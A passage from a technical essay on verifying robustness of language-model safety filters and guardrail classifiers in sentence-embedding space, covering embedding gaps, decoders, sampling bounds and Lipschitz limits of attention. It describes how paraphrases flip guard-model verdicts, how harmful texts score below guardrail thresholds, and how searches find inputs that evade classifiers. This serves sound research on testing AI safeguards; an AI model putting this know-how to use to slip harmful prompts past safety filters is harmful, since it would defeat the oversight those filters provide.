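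### Why not test the texts directly?

If a perturbation set is small enough to run through the encoder one text at a time, it is usually small enough to run through the model. Suppose a developer lists 25 paraphrases of a prompt and wants a deterministic classifier to treat them all alike. Running the classifier on all 25 shows whether it does. Verifying a ball around their vectors proves nothing more about those paraphrases, and the proof may fail because of a vector that belongs to none of them.

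In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used the direct method, testing six guard models (which judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe) on sets of paraphrased answers. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, below the cut-off of 0.5. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 0.06% to 0.8% of cases where a model was confident that the original answer was safe, and in 36% to 75% of cases where it was confident that the original was unsafe.

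Finding these failures did not require an encoder, and each one comes with a sentence that a developer can read and add to the training data. Pinneri and Louizos then trained the models to give paraphrases similar scores, which cut the average rate of reversals by 45% to 81%.

The objection is right for short lists and a fast model, but an encoder still helps in at least three situations. The most important is when the set is too large to list, such as every combination of synonyms in a film review. The interval calculation in CISS bounds the movement of all these variants at once.

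An encoder can also save computation when each direct test takes many runs. A smoothed classifier needs tens of thousands of runs to establish its answer for one text, so testing 25 paraphrases at 30,000 runs each would take 750,000 runs. Certifying a ball around the original takes only 30,000, and the encoder then runs once per paraphrase to check that its vector is inside the ball.

Finally, a verified region may contain sentences that nobody thought to list. This is the main appeal of verifying regions of sentence vectors, because people can phrase the same question in endless ways. However, there is no displacement bound for "every way of asking this question", so one can only measure how many new phrasings land in the region.

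### Measuring the embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues study this mismatch between a verified region and the sentences it is meant to represent, which they call the embedding gap. A region can contain almost no sentences besides the one at its centre, and it can also contain sentences from a different class.

The researchers worked with two filters. One had to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because some laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is one. The other had to recognise medical questions. Each filter used a fixed sentence encoder followed by a small network that took 30 numbers as input, and the proofs cover only the small network. The tests used 3,400 sentences from the robot-question class and 989 medical questions, with a region drawn around each.

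The simplest region was a cube centred on the sentence's vector, which is a ball in the maximum norm. For the alternative, a program made variants of the sentence by adding typing errors, changing words or rewording the whole, and the encoder turned them into vectors. The researchers then rotated the axes to follow the directions in which these vectors spread out most, and drew the smallest box along those axes that contained them all. Without the rotation, a long thin group of vectors lying diagonally would need a large and mostly empty box.

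The table shows the share of regions that a verifier called ERAN can prove to have a constant answer. It also shows the share of newly generated variants whose vectors fall inside at least one region, which Casadio and colleagues call generalisability.

| Region | Robot questions: variants inside | Robot questions: regions verified | Medical: variants inside | Medical: regions verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
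| Cubes reaching 0.005 from the centre | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Cubes reaching 0.05 from the centre | 38.47% | 0.00% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Rotated boxes around variants | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |
| One box for the class, trimmed to exclude other sentences | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% | 0.00% |

The small cubes verified at a high rate, but that rate alone is misleading because the 989 medical cubes contained only ten of the 11,209 variants. Enlarging the cubes tenfold captured far more variants, but then almost no cubes verified.

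Boxes built from variants improve this trade-off. For the medical questions, they contained about as many variants as the larger cubes, and ERAN verified ten times as many of the boxes. ERAN's bounds are loose, so Casadio and colleagues repeated the test with Marabou, which can in principle settle every case. Marabou verified 62% of the medical boxes and 38% of the larger cubes. For the robot questions, it verified 12% of the boxes and 2% of the cubes.

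A region's volume is a poor measure of how much language it covers. The robot-question boxes together fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the smallest box around the whole training set, but they contain nearly half of the new variants.

Casadio and colleagues considerably raised the share of verified boxes by searching each box for the vector that the network handled worst and training the network to classify it correctly. Marabou then verified 45% of the robot-question boxes and 82% of the medical ones, while test accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. A newer verifier, αβ-CROWN, raised the medical figure to 88%. Adding the variants to the training data without this search lowered the medical figure from 62% to 38%.

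The percentages of variants in the table count every region, including those that failed verification. Largely the same programs also made the test variants and the boxes, starting from the same sentences. The 47.67% therefore measures coverage of new typing errors and word changes in familiar questions, not how many questions from a new user would land in a box.

In a later experiment, the researchers reworded the sentences with Vicuna, an open chatbot, and counted only verified boxes. For the best networks, these boxes contained 21.65% of the robot-question variants and 70.6% of the medical ones. But the totals of 44,013 and 15,530 variants match the numbers generated to build the boxes, and the percentages are close to the shares of boxes that were verified, 21.89% and 73.47%. The experiment therefore appears to measure how many known variants a proof covers, and the network could have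 classified all of those directly.

The encoder also mattered. Before any filtering of the variants, Marabou verified 71% of the medical boxes with an encoder of 22 million parameters, but only 25% with one of 2.7 billion. The larger encoder's boxes had far greater volumes.

### Sentences that do not belong in the box

The filter gives every sentence inside a verified box the same label, so the proof also guarantees the wrong label for any sentence of another class that falls inside. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error. In their example, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks, "are you one?" Vicuna reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a verified box contains both sentences, the filter must treat the second as a question about identity.

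To measure how often this happens, they generated variants of sentences from outside the class and checked whether any fell inside a verified box. At most 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained one for robot questions, and none did for medical questions.

That is probably a large underestimate for the robot questions, because the test checks only for variants of sentences that started outside the class. It misses sentences that started inside the class and lost their meaning when reworded, like the one above, and the method deliberately draws its boxes around those.

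The paper's human check suggests that such sentences are common. Two annotators judged that 20% and 24% of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions no longer fit their label. If one rewording in five is wrong and each box contains four rewordings, about 59% of boxes would contain at least one wrong sentence, assuming the errors are independent. Errors probably cluster in awkward sentences, which would lower that figure, but it is unlikely to fall to 0.09%. The annotators also disagreed fairly often about which rewordings had changed class, so the specification is uncertain even for people.

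Casadio and colleagues removed variants whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. This raised the share of verified boxes from 16% to 22% for robot questions and from 71% to 73% for medical ones. The filter can't reliably remove variants that change the original's meaning, because it measures similarity with the same kind of encoder whose mistakes cause the problem.

The errors of a filter like this are tolerable, because labelling an ordinary question as one about identity only leads to an unnecessary disclosure. A certificate for the opposite class, that everything in a box is safe to pass on, would be much more dangerous, because any harmful prompt in the box would be certain to get through.

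### A test of guardrail classifiers

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied the box method to guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the vector that each classifier computes just before its final step, rather than one from a separate encoder, so the encoder is nearly the whole model.

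The final step is simple enough to verify exactly. It multiplies each coordinate xᵢ of the vector by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the total through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A higher total always gives a higher score. To find the lowest score in a box, one therefore needs only the lowest total, and each coordinate can be minimised separately:

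lowest total = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the box along coordinate i. If the weight is positive, the worst value is the lower end, and if it is negative, the worst value is the upper end. This picks out one corner of the box. If that corner scores above the threshold for "harmful", so does every vector in the box. The calculation takes one pass through the coordinates, however large the model is.

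Suppose, for example, that the total is 2x₁ − x₂ and two harmful prompts have the vectors (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 2). Both totals are 1, which gives a score of 0.73, above a threshold of 0.5. The smallest upright box around them also contains the corner (0.5, 2), where the total is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the proof fails for the box even though both prompts pass. Rotating the axes shrinks the box to the line segment between the two prompts, where every total is 1, and the proof succeeds. With thousands of prompts and hundreds of coordinates, a rotated box still has corners far from any prompt.

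Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic statements about groups of people. They tried one rotated box around all the vectors, then several boxes around clusters of similar vectors. They also tried two thresholds, one that balanced missed harmful texts against false alarms and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in a separate evaluation set. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers.

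### Does a failing vector have a prompt behind it?

The verifier returns the worst corner of the box as a vector, without any corresponding text. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't convert this vector into a prompt. There may be no text that produces it or anything near it, in which case nobody could use it to get past the classifier.

They therefore checked the known texts and found that some already scored far too low. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, while even the lower thresholds were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. So the classifiers do miss harmful text, and empty corners don't fully explain the failures.

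But this also means that the single-box proof could never have succeeded, because a box fails if it contains any text that scores below the threshold. A tighter region would not have helped either. The lowest total over the convex hull of a set of vectors always occurs at one of those vectors, so for this kind of final step, verifying the hull amounts to checking that every known text passes. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same failures, along with the sentences responsible.

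The clustered boxes are less clear, because the clustering program can leave out unusual texts. Some of those boxes may fail only at a corner. The verifier's answer alone doesn't show whether the classifier misses real prompts or the box is too large. If every known text had passed and only a corner had failed, it would still be unclear whether a harmful prompt could get through.

A successful proof would also have been hard to interpret. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the held-out harmful texts, so a certificate for that box would not have covered most similar texts. GPT-2's box contained 83% of them but also at least 40% of the harmless texts, and a classifier certified on that box would have had to block every harmless text inside it.

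The method also lacks a displacement bound, which would limit how far a changed word can move the vector. It verifies only the last step, not the transformer that produces the vector. An attacker who rewords a known harmful prompt could therefore move its vector outside the box.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful vectors, and calculated how much of each distribution scores above the balanced threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe random vectors drawn from the fitted distributions, which may fit the harmful vectors badly. Llama's classifier caught all 100 harmful texts in the evaluation set, compared with 80% of its fitted distribution, which ignores any correlation between coordinates.

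### Do harmless edits move the vector less?

Even a proved displacement bound is useful only if the encoder keeps changes of meaning outside the ball. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes a test for this that anyone can run on a single text. It starts with two finite lists. One contains edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms and harmless typing errors, and the other contains edits that change it, such as negations and swapped names. The selective gap is

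Δ² = (smallest movement among meaning-changing edits)² − (largest movement among meaning-preserving edits)².

If the gap is positive, some radius includes every harmless edit on the list and excludes every harmful one. If it is negative, any ball that includes all the harmless edits also includes at least one edit that changes the meaning.

In the SONAR test, the sentence about grants has a negative gap. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the difference between 1 and the cosine similarity. The harmless edit has a similarity of 0.96, which gives a squared distance of 0.08, and the negation has a similarity of 0.98, which gives 0.04. The gap is therefore −0.04, and a certified radius of 0.3 would cover both edits.

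Koomullil measured the gap for 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. A language model wrote 25 meaning-preserving and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and a panel of three other models checked them, with high agreement. The gap was positive for 30% of the questions with a commercial encoder from OpenAI and 20% with an open one. Koomullil set targets of 80% and 60% in advance.

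This is probably because a negation changes one or two words of a short question, while a good paraphrase may change nearly all of them. Embeddings seem to depend largely on wording, so the paraphrase moves the embedding further. For long paragraphs, the gap was positive in 98% to 100% of cases.

The test is strict because it compares the worst harmless edit with the worst harmful one, so one odd paraphrase can make the gap negative. That strictness suits a certificate, which has to hold for every text in its set. Adding edits to either list can shrink the gap but never widen it, so a positive gap for 40 edits doesn't show that the gap will stay positive when a forty-first is added.

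Koomullil also proves a bound for search systems that doesn't require a positive gap. These systems rank documents by the similarity between the question's vector and each document's vector. If the document vectors have length 1 and no listed paraphrase moves the question's vector by more than 0.3, then none of them can change the question's similarity to any document by more than 0.3. A document with a similarity of 0.84 therefore stays above a cut-off of 0.5. The encoder is part of the search system, so the result applies to the texts themselves, and one measurement covers millions of documents, including any added later.

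In practice, the bound was too loose to predict much. The ten highest-ranked documents changed for 81% to 85% of the paraphrases, and the measured movement could not separate the paraphrases that changed the ranking from those that did not.

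## Decoders and the return from vectors to text

The verifier that Kezins and colleagues used returned failing vectors that nobody could turn into prompts, because an encoder works in one direction only. A decoder works in the other direction and turns a vector into a text. With both maps, a developer can examine a chatbot's behaviour around a prompt x in four steps:

1. Encode the prompt as a vector, z = E(x).
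2. Move to a nearby vector z′.
3. Decode z′ into a new prompt, D(z′).
4. Run the model on that prompt to get the answer M(D(z′)).

The model needs no changes and never processes a vector that corresponds to no text. Every failure also comes with a readable prompt. But the function to certify is now h(z) = M(D(z)), so a proof covers only prompts that the decoder returns.

### SONAR and the round trip

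A text autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder can recover a text from its vector. SONAR, the encoder that placed a sentence about grants closer to its negation than to a harmless variant, is half of such a pair. *SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) describes how both halves were built from a translation model for 200 languages. An ordinary translation decoder can use every token of the source sentence, but SONAR's decoder receives only a single vector, the average of the encoder's outputs. That vector has 1,024 numbers, according to *SONAR-LLM* (2025).

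Training has three goals. The main one is for the decoder to translate the sentence into another language. The second, with a tenth of the weight, is to bring the vectors of a sentence and its translation closer together. The third, with a hundredth of the weight, is to restore a sentence after noise has damaged the encoder's input.

A comparison by Duquenne and colleagues shows why the weight on restoring the text is small. The reconstruction score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of word pieces the original and the decoded text share. The search error is the share of sentences that the encoder fails to match with their English translations when the candidates include near-copies with a changed name, number or causal link.

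| Training | Reconstruction score | Search error |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain copying | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| SONAR's three goals | 32.4 | 15.2% |
| SONAR's three goals, then further training of the decoder | 41.7 | 15.2% |

With plain copying, one vector can store nearly all of a sentence's wording, but the search error more than triples. An encoder that keeps exact wording tends to lose the arrangement by meaning that made sentence vectors attractive. For the last row, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder on random points between the vectors of a sentence and its translation.

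Round-trip error is the difference between a text x and its reconstruction D(E(x)). In one example, SONAR returned a long sentence about diabetes research with "chair" changed to "chairman", "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages". A reader would probably accept this as the same sentence, but a certificate must specify exactly which prompts it covers.

A proof that h is constant on a ball around z covers the reconstruction of the original prompt, which may differ from the prompt itself. It covers another prompt x′ if the vector of x′ lies in the ball and D(E(x′)) = x′. The displacement bound from the previous section guarantees only that the vector lies in the ball. If the decoder turns "cautioned" into "warned" everywhere in the ball, the proof covers the version with "warned" and not the one the user typed.

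Newer autoencoders have much smaller round-trip errors. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) split a small language model at a middle layer, using the lower layers to encode and the upper layers to decode. Their best version reproduced 97.4% of news documents of up to 1,024 tokens word for word, and 82.4% of a set of texts written by GPT-4o. It stores each text as 256 vectors of 896 numbers each, 224 times as many numbers as a SONAR vector. Pathak and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between fidelity, compression and the smoothness of the space. They tested ordinary prose, so it is unclear how well the system would reproduce an attack suffix made of nearly random tokens.

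A developer could also pass every user's prompt through the encoder and decoder before the model reads it. The system's answer to x′ is then h(E(x′)) by construction, so round-trip error no longer weakens the proof. But the model would answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked, which would be a serious problem for code, names and quotations.

### Why a deterministic decoder must jump

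SONAR normally decodes by beam search, which keeps the five best partial sentences at each step and returns the best complete one. A simpler decoder, which *Deterministic Decoding for Discrete Data in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) defines formally, takes the highest-scoring token at each step. Both are deterministic, so the same vector always gives the same text.

No training method can make such a decoder continuous unless it returns the same text everywhere. The proof needs only a straight line:

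1. Suppose the decoder is continuous on a ball of vectors, and returns text A at z₀ and a different text B at z₁.
2. Walk from z₀ to z₁ along z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁, with t running from 0 to 1. A ball contains the whole line between any two of its points, so the walk never leaves it.
3. Texts are separate items with nothing in between. Continuity therefore means that the decoder returns exactly the same text at all vectors close enough to a given one.
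4. Let t* be the point up to which the decoder has returned only A. If it also returns A at t*, it must return A slightly beyond t*, which contradicts the choice of t*. If it returns another text at t*, it must return that text slightly before t* as well, where it returns A.

Both cases are impossible, so the decoder jumps somewhere on the line. Wang (2026) gives the general version in *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* A continuous map sends a connected set (one in a single piece) to another connected set, but a finite set of two or more texts is not connected.

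A jump in the decoder is harmless if the model gives the same answer to the texts on both sides. If this holds at every boundary in the ball, h is constant there and the prompt is fully robust within the ball. But if the model's score for some class differs even slightly between two texts that the decoder returns for points in the ball, the score must jump too. A continuous score would take every value between those two, and there are uncountably many such values but only countably many texts.

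A function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant. If the score changes by 0.3 between two vectors a millionth of a unit apart, the ratio of score change to distance is 300,000, and closer pairs across the jump give ratios that grow without limit. So the score on decoded texts is either the same throughout the ball or has no Lipschitz constant L for the formula R = m/(2L).

An image classifier's output also changes discontinuously when it picks a class. The Lipschitz certificate still works because it applies to the scores the classifier computes before picking a class. The same approach works for a decoder's token scores, where a wide margin proves that the decoded text stays the same within some radius. But that covers only one text. Covering a second text means crossing one of the decoder's decision boundaries, and the model that reads the decoded text receives the chosen tokens without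 their scores.

The proof guarantees only one jump, but there are probably many. *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) found discontinuities everywhere, densely packed, in the vector spaces of an earlier kind of text autoencoder. *When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a vector can be very similar to the right one and still decode to the wrong tokens.

### Decoding to a distribution

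A decoder assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole text, which changes gradually with the vector if the network is continuous. Suppose a small step in the vector lowers the probability of text A from 51% to 49% and raises that of text B from 49% to 51%. A decoder that always returns the likelier text switches from A to B, even though each probability changed by only two percentage points.

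*BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) searches a space of vectors for high-scoring texts. If the decoder always picks the most likely token, the score is constant within each region of the space, so a search method has no slope to follow. If the decoder samples, the expected score varies continuously with the vector. *DiLaDiff* (2026) describes another randomized decoder, in which the vector seems to determine the general meaning and the wording is left to chance.

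A Lipschitz certificate is possible again in this setting. Suppose that moving the vector by one unit changes the probability of any set of texts by at most K. Let p be the probability that a prompt drawn at z gets a certain answer from the model. At distance r the probability is at least p − Kr, so that answer keeps its majority up to a radius of

R = (p − ½) / K.

With p = 0.9 and K = 0.5, the radius is 0.8.

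However, the guarantee only limits the share of draws that can fail. Near the edge of that ball, almost half of the decoded prompts may get a different answer. A stricter threshold helps, but even a proof that at most 5% of draws fail allows a particular prompt drawn with probability 5% to fail every time.

K can also be very large. Suppose the decoder chooses between two texts, and the gap between their scores changes at a rate of a per unit of distance. The probability of choosing either text then changes at a rate of up to a/(4T), where T is the sampling temperature. With a = 10, that is 2.5 per unit at T = 1 and 25 at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the jump returns. Raising T smooths the function but makes the decoded texts less faithful to the vector.

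Randomized smoothing doesn't require knowing K. A developer can decode each noisy copy of z deterministically and take a majority vote over the model's answers. The usual certified radius applies despite the jumps, so any prompt whose vector lies within that radius of z gets the same majority answer. This theorem about prompts doesn't depend on round-trip error, but it covers the whole procedure of adding noise, decoding and voting, not the chatbot on its own.

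### What 300 clean samples prove

A cheaper test draws random vectors around z, decodes them and counts how often the model fails. Suppose 300 independent samples produce no failure. If the true failure rate under this sampling is q, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% at

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 1%.

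*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of bound to the outputs a model samples for one fixed prompt. Its version reserves half of the allowed error for a lower limit, which would raise the figure for 300 samples to 1.22%. In the paper's example, the model produced no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 for the same prompt. A bound applies only to the temperature at which the outputs were sampled or, for vectors, to the amount of noise with which they were drawn.

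The bound also doesn't cover the worst nearby vector, which an attacker would look for. Wang compared worst-case and random changes in ELF, a system that uses a vector of 512 numbers for each token. Half of the token vectors lie more than 5.6 units from the nearest point where the decoded token changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate moves a vector about 22.6 units, four times as far, yet it left the share of correctly decoded tokens unchanged at 96.7%.

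The noise spreads over 512 directions, so only about one unit of it points towards any given boundary. It crosses a boundary 5.6 units away about once in 93 million draws, but someone who knows the direction can cross that boundary by moving the vector only 5.6 units.

Wang repeated the comparison on four text decoders. Shifts aimed at the nearest boundary changed 47% to 77% of the tokens, while random shifts of the same length changed almost none. The test largely guarantees a high rate for the aimed shifts, because they go exactly as far as the boundary, so the near-zero rate for random shifts is the informative result. In four image decoders, errors from an image generator did only 0.85 to 1.94 times as much damage as random errors of the same size. An image system that stores pictures as discrete codes behaved like the text decoders, which suggests that the cause is the discrete choice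 rather than language itself.

One of the four text decoders comes from *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), which presents its vector space as robust because reconstruction accuracy stays around 0.92 under moderate random noise. In Wang's test, deliberately chosen shifts changed 77% of this decoder's tokens. These results can both be right, because the first is an average over random directions and the second concerns the worst direction.

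The 300 samples may also decode to far fewer than 300 distinct prompts. In *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018), an ordinary autoencoder returned the identical sentence for repeated samples around a vector. If all 300 samples decode to the same sentence, the bound is still valid, but the developer has tested only one prompt. Reporting the number of distinct decoded texts would reveal this.

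A prompt that the decoder never returns has zero probability under this kind of sampling. A decoder trained on ordinary sentences may never produce the odd strings that automated attacks find, and even 300,000 clean samples would then provide no evidence about how the model responds to those strings.

### Searching between texts

Searching for failures finds more of them than random sampling does. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses SONAR's vector space to test models that mark the part of a picture that answers a question, such as what a girl might be using to eat her dessert. It samples vectors around the question's vector, decodes them into new questions, and measures how well the model marks the picture for each one. It then shifts its sampling towards vectors that produced worse results, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

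On one set of 300 questions, SPARTA found an accepted paraphrase that cut a model's accuracy by at least a tenth in 24% to 45% of cases, depending on the model. For the most widely used model, SPARTA succeeded in 42% of cases, compared with 25% when a language model wrote one paraphrase of each question. SPARTA made many more attempts, so the comparison does not show that searching vectors is better than searching texts.

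A nearby vector also may not decode to a paraphrase. Zinkovich and colleagues filtered the decoded questions with a language model, a formatting check and a limit on cosine distance. They compared this filter with human judgements on 310 pairs and found that about a third of the paraphrases it accepted were not valid. If the same share applied to the 42%, the true figure would be about 28%. The models clearly have failures near ordinary questions, but distance in SONAR's space doesn't determine which decoded texts should get the same answer.

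Part of the reason may be that the space encodes more than meaning. Zinkovich and colleagues found that one coordinate of SONAR's vectors has a correlation of −0.956 with the length of the text. A long paraphrase of a short text therefore differs from it along that coordinate, even if the meaning is identical.

Agarwal and colleagues define an interpolation error, ε, to measure how well decoded meaning follows the vectors. Ideally, if one mixes the vectors of several texts, the decoded text has an embedding equal to the same mix of the texts' embeddings. The error ε is the largest average distance from this ideal over all permitted mixes. If a task's score changes by at most L per unit of embedding distance, and the embedding of a text s is at distance c from the ideal mix, then the expected score of the decoded texts is within L(c + ε) of the score of s.

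They measured a related quantity halfway between 40 pairs of words. The average embedding of the decoded words lay 0.338 from the ideal midpoint. By comparison, the median distance from an unseen word to the nearest of their 3,072 training words was 0.59. The 0.338 figure can only understate ε, because it averages the decoded words' embeddings before taking the distance and covers only some of the mixes.

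The bound suits their main task, a guessing game in which the score is a similarity between embeddings, so L is 1 by definition. It is much weaker for questions of safety or truth. The sentence about grants and its negation are only 0.2 apart in SONAR's space, so a score that drops from 1 to 0 between them requires L to be at least 5. With an ε of 0.338, the bound would then allow the score to change by 1.7, which is more than its whole range.

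### Giving the model the vector itself

One can also skip the decoder and feed an intermediate vector straight into the model. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, replaced a word in a prompt with points on the line between the token embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". These points match no token. When the prompt asked whether the items were red, Llama 3's answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no" along the line. It classified every point as a fruit.

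When asked for the items' most common colour, Llama 3 and several other models answered "red" and "yellow" for the two words at the ends of the line, but "green" in the middle. A proof that the model never answers "green" anywhere on this line would fail because of vectors that no user can type. A decoder that returned the nearest word would hide this behaviour, because the model would receive only actual words.

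So the model can respond differently to a vector and to the text decoded from it. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) produced an extreme case of this in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained continuous prompts, which are lists of vectors placed before the input to make a model do a task, while also pushing each vector towards a token of an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web.

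With GPT-2 Large, the continuous prompts still worked. Accuracy at sorting film reviews into positive and negative fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, even though replacing each vector with its nearest token reproduced 98% of the unrelated text. On four of the five datasets, the overlap was at least 94% and the relative loss of accuracy was at most 2%. The nearest token was the one with the highest dot product, so some vectors may have been fairly far from their tokens in ordinary distance, although training penalised that distance too.

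A prompt that reads as harmless after this kind of decoding may therefore make the model do something else when the model receives the vectors directly. The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker for very short prompts, where overlap with a four-token text stayed below 60%.

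## Where Lipschitz bounds fail in language models

Feeding vectors directly into a model avoids the jumps of a decoder, but the certificate then depends on how fast the model's output can change. The certified radius R = m/(2L) requires a Lipschitz constant L that is finite and preferably small. LipsLev computes one for small convolutional networks, but a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant because of how attention weighs tokens.

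### A slope with no upper limit

For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors. To get the weights, it takes the dot product of that token's vector with every token's vector, raises e to the power of each result, and divides each of these values by their sum. Learned matrices also transform the vectors.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be any vectors. The theorem holds for both Euclidean distance and the maximum norm, and for any number of heads, as long as the learned matrices are not zero.

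The simplest case shows why. Let each vector be a single number and every learned weight be 1, and take three tokens: x, s and −s. The first output is

f(x) = (x·e^(x²) + s·e^(xs) − s·e^(−xs)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xs) + e^(−xs)).

At x = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. The derivative there is

f′(0) = 2s²/3 + 1/3.

The term 2s²/3 is the variance of the numbers 0, s and −s, and 1/3 is the first token's own weight. The slope is the sum of the two, which is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100. Since s has no upper limit, no constant bounds the slope for every input.

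With s = 10, moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises the weight on s from 33% to 66% and the output from 0 to 5.8. With s = 100, a step one tenth as long, from 0 to 0.01, raises the output ten times as much, to 57.5.

The function in this example is smooth, and its slope at each input is finite. The theorem rules out a single Lipschitz constant for the whole vector space, but not a constant on a limited region.

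Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed prompt length. It compares two tokens by the squared distance between them instead of their dot product, so distant tokens get almost no weight. With this version, the slope in the example is 1.4 when s = 1 and about 1 when s is 10 or 100. However, a proof about this version doesn't apply to models that use dot products.

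### Real inputs are bounded

The theorem relies on arbitrarily large inputs, which a trained model never receives. Its vocabulary is finite, so the first layer's inputs are bounded. Before attention, a normalization step rescales each token's vector. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that this keeps the length of every vector within some bound R that depends only on the model's learned parameters. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded this way.

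Luo and colleagues list three bounds on that constant, by Hu and colleagues (2024), Castin and colleagues, and Yudin and colleagues (2025). The table shows each bound for the scalar example with s = 10, where the slope is 67. Here n is the number of tokens.

| Bound | What it grows with | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (2024) | n(n + 1), and the squared length of the whole input | 4,800 |
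| Castin and colleagues | √n, and the squared length R² of the longest token vector | 624 |
| Yudin and colleagues (2025) | The squared length of the whole input, and how evenly attention is spread | 134 |

The lowest value comes from the formula that uses the attention weights at this input, but certifying a region requires the largest value of that formula anywhere in the region. The bound of 624 already covers every input whose numbers lie between −10 and 10, and the function may be steeper at some of those inputs than at the example.

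The bound grows with prompt length. With R = 20 and learned weights of size 1, the formula by Castin and colleagues gives about 14,000 for 100 tokens and 139,000 for 10,000 tokens. A tighter proof won't remove this growth, because they also proved that some inputs reach a slope proportional to √n at any realistic prompt length. A separate bound doesn't depend on length, but it grows exponentially with R² and is far larger in practice.

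When Castin and colleagues ran ordinary text, taken from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, through BERT, the slope of an attention layer grew more slowly than √n, roughly as the fourth root of the length n. Making a passage 16 times longer would then double the slope, whereas √n growth would quadruple it. The slope did follow √n on inputs they built to be steep, with vectors about as long as real ones. But they placed those vectors directly into a layer, and there may be no prompt that produces them. In the pretrained GPT-2, however, the slope on real text sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had longer token vectors.

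Normalization also weakens Lipschitz bounds. It divides a vector by a measure of the vector's size, which magnifies differences between very small vectors. Programs add a small number ε to the calculation to avoid dividing by zero, and the magnification can then reach 1/√ε, or about 316 when ε is 0.00001. If ε is zero, normalization has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Multiplying the layers

Certifying a whole model requires a Lipschitz constant for the whole model, usually calculated by multiplying the constants of its layers. Each transformer layer adds an update to its input, so the layer's constant can be as large as 1 plus the update's constant. If every update had a constant of 1, the bound for each layer would be 2, and the product over 32 layers would be 2³², or about four billion. A margin of 0.6 would then give a certified radius of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, which is far too small to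 reach another token's embedding.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants overestimates the network's constant when the layers stretch different directions most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

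One response is to train the model so that the product stays small, as developers of image classifiers do. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues tried this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) by limiting how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector throughout training. They also removed the normalization steps and modified attention. For a small image classifier, the method cut the bound from 7,619 to 15 without lowering accuracy.

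Language was much harder. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When Newhouse and colleagues relaxed the limits enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

The proven Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is a poor guide to how the constrained model behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. The constrained model may well be the less sensitive of the two. But these measurements cover only one batch, and a certificate would have to use the proven bound.

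The Lipschitz bounds discussed so far fail because they are too large. Dividing a margin by a product of per-layer constants gives a certified radius too small to be useful. Methods that bound the output over one small region, such as interval bounds and linear bounds, can still work on transformers, although they also become looser with depth.

### A jump at each chosen token

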